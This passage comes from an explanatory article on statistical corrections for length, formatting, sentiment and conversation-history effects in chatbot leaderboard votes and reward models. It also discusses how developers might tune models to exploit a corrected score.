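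Hu and colleagues tested how much of long answers' advantage comes from their content, using GPT-4 as the judge. Telling GPT-4 to be detailed raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers, but copying the same answer three times lowered it. People also dislike padding, as an earlier section described, so much of the positive effect LMSYS found for length may come from the content of the longer answers.

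If half of the 0.3 in the worked example came from useful content, the correction should subtract only 0.15, which leaves A with 56% of the votes instead of 53%. If all of it did, the original 60% was right. An analyst who doesn't know how much did can report the result with and without the correction, and treat a ranking as uncertain if the order changes.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues offer a similar adjustment for reward models, which lets the developer subtract only part of the estimated bias. For example, if the instructions ask for concise answers, a shorter answer is better, so the developer shouldn't remove the whole relationship between length and reward. Someone still has to decide how much to subtract, because the right amount can't be worked out from the reward scores.

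A feature's estimated effect can also include the effect of a related feature left out of the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the estimated effect of lists was 0.111. When it included length, the effect fell to 0.031, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Similarly, the estimated effect of length may include raters' preference for worked examples or a confident tone. Researchers can control only for features they identify and can measure. Arena later added a control for sentiment because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones.

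### Can developers game a corrected score?

Developers tune models for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Correcting for length and formatting removes the reward for some of this tuning, but not for charm, flattery or anything else the correction doesn't cover.

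A model can also benefit from the correction. Suppose two models are equally good at simple factual questions, where voters don't care about length, and one writes answers a standard deviation shorter. Each gets half of the votes. If the analyst applies the length effect of 0.3 estimated from all kinds of question, the model with shorter answers gets a corrected share of 57%. A developer who knew the formula could raise a model's corrected share by shortening its answers wherever voters wouldn't mind. Estimating a separate length effect for each kind of question would reduce this advantage, but each estimate would come from fewer votes.

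### Effects that leave no trace in the text

All the features in LMSYS's original formula can be counted in the answers, but an analyst can add other influences if the platform records them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, since users may rate a model lower when they have to wait for its answer.

In May 2026, Arena began to correct for an effect of the earlier conversation. Since March, it had turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that voters in these contests favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry formula. The company effect may not be entirely a bias, because a related model may continue the conversation more smoothly, and people who chose to chat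 with one company's model may like its style.

Arena could make this correction because its records show who wrote the earlier replies and the contests included models from other companies. An analyst can't estimate the effect of something that wasn't recorded, such as the voter's tiredness, or something that never varied. For example, if the chatbot being rated asked for every score in a dataset, any effect of politeness would be part of every score, and correcting for length or formatting wouldn't remove it.
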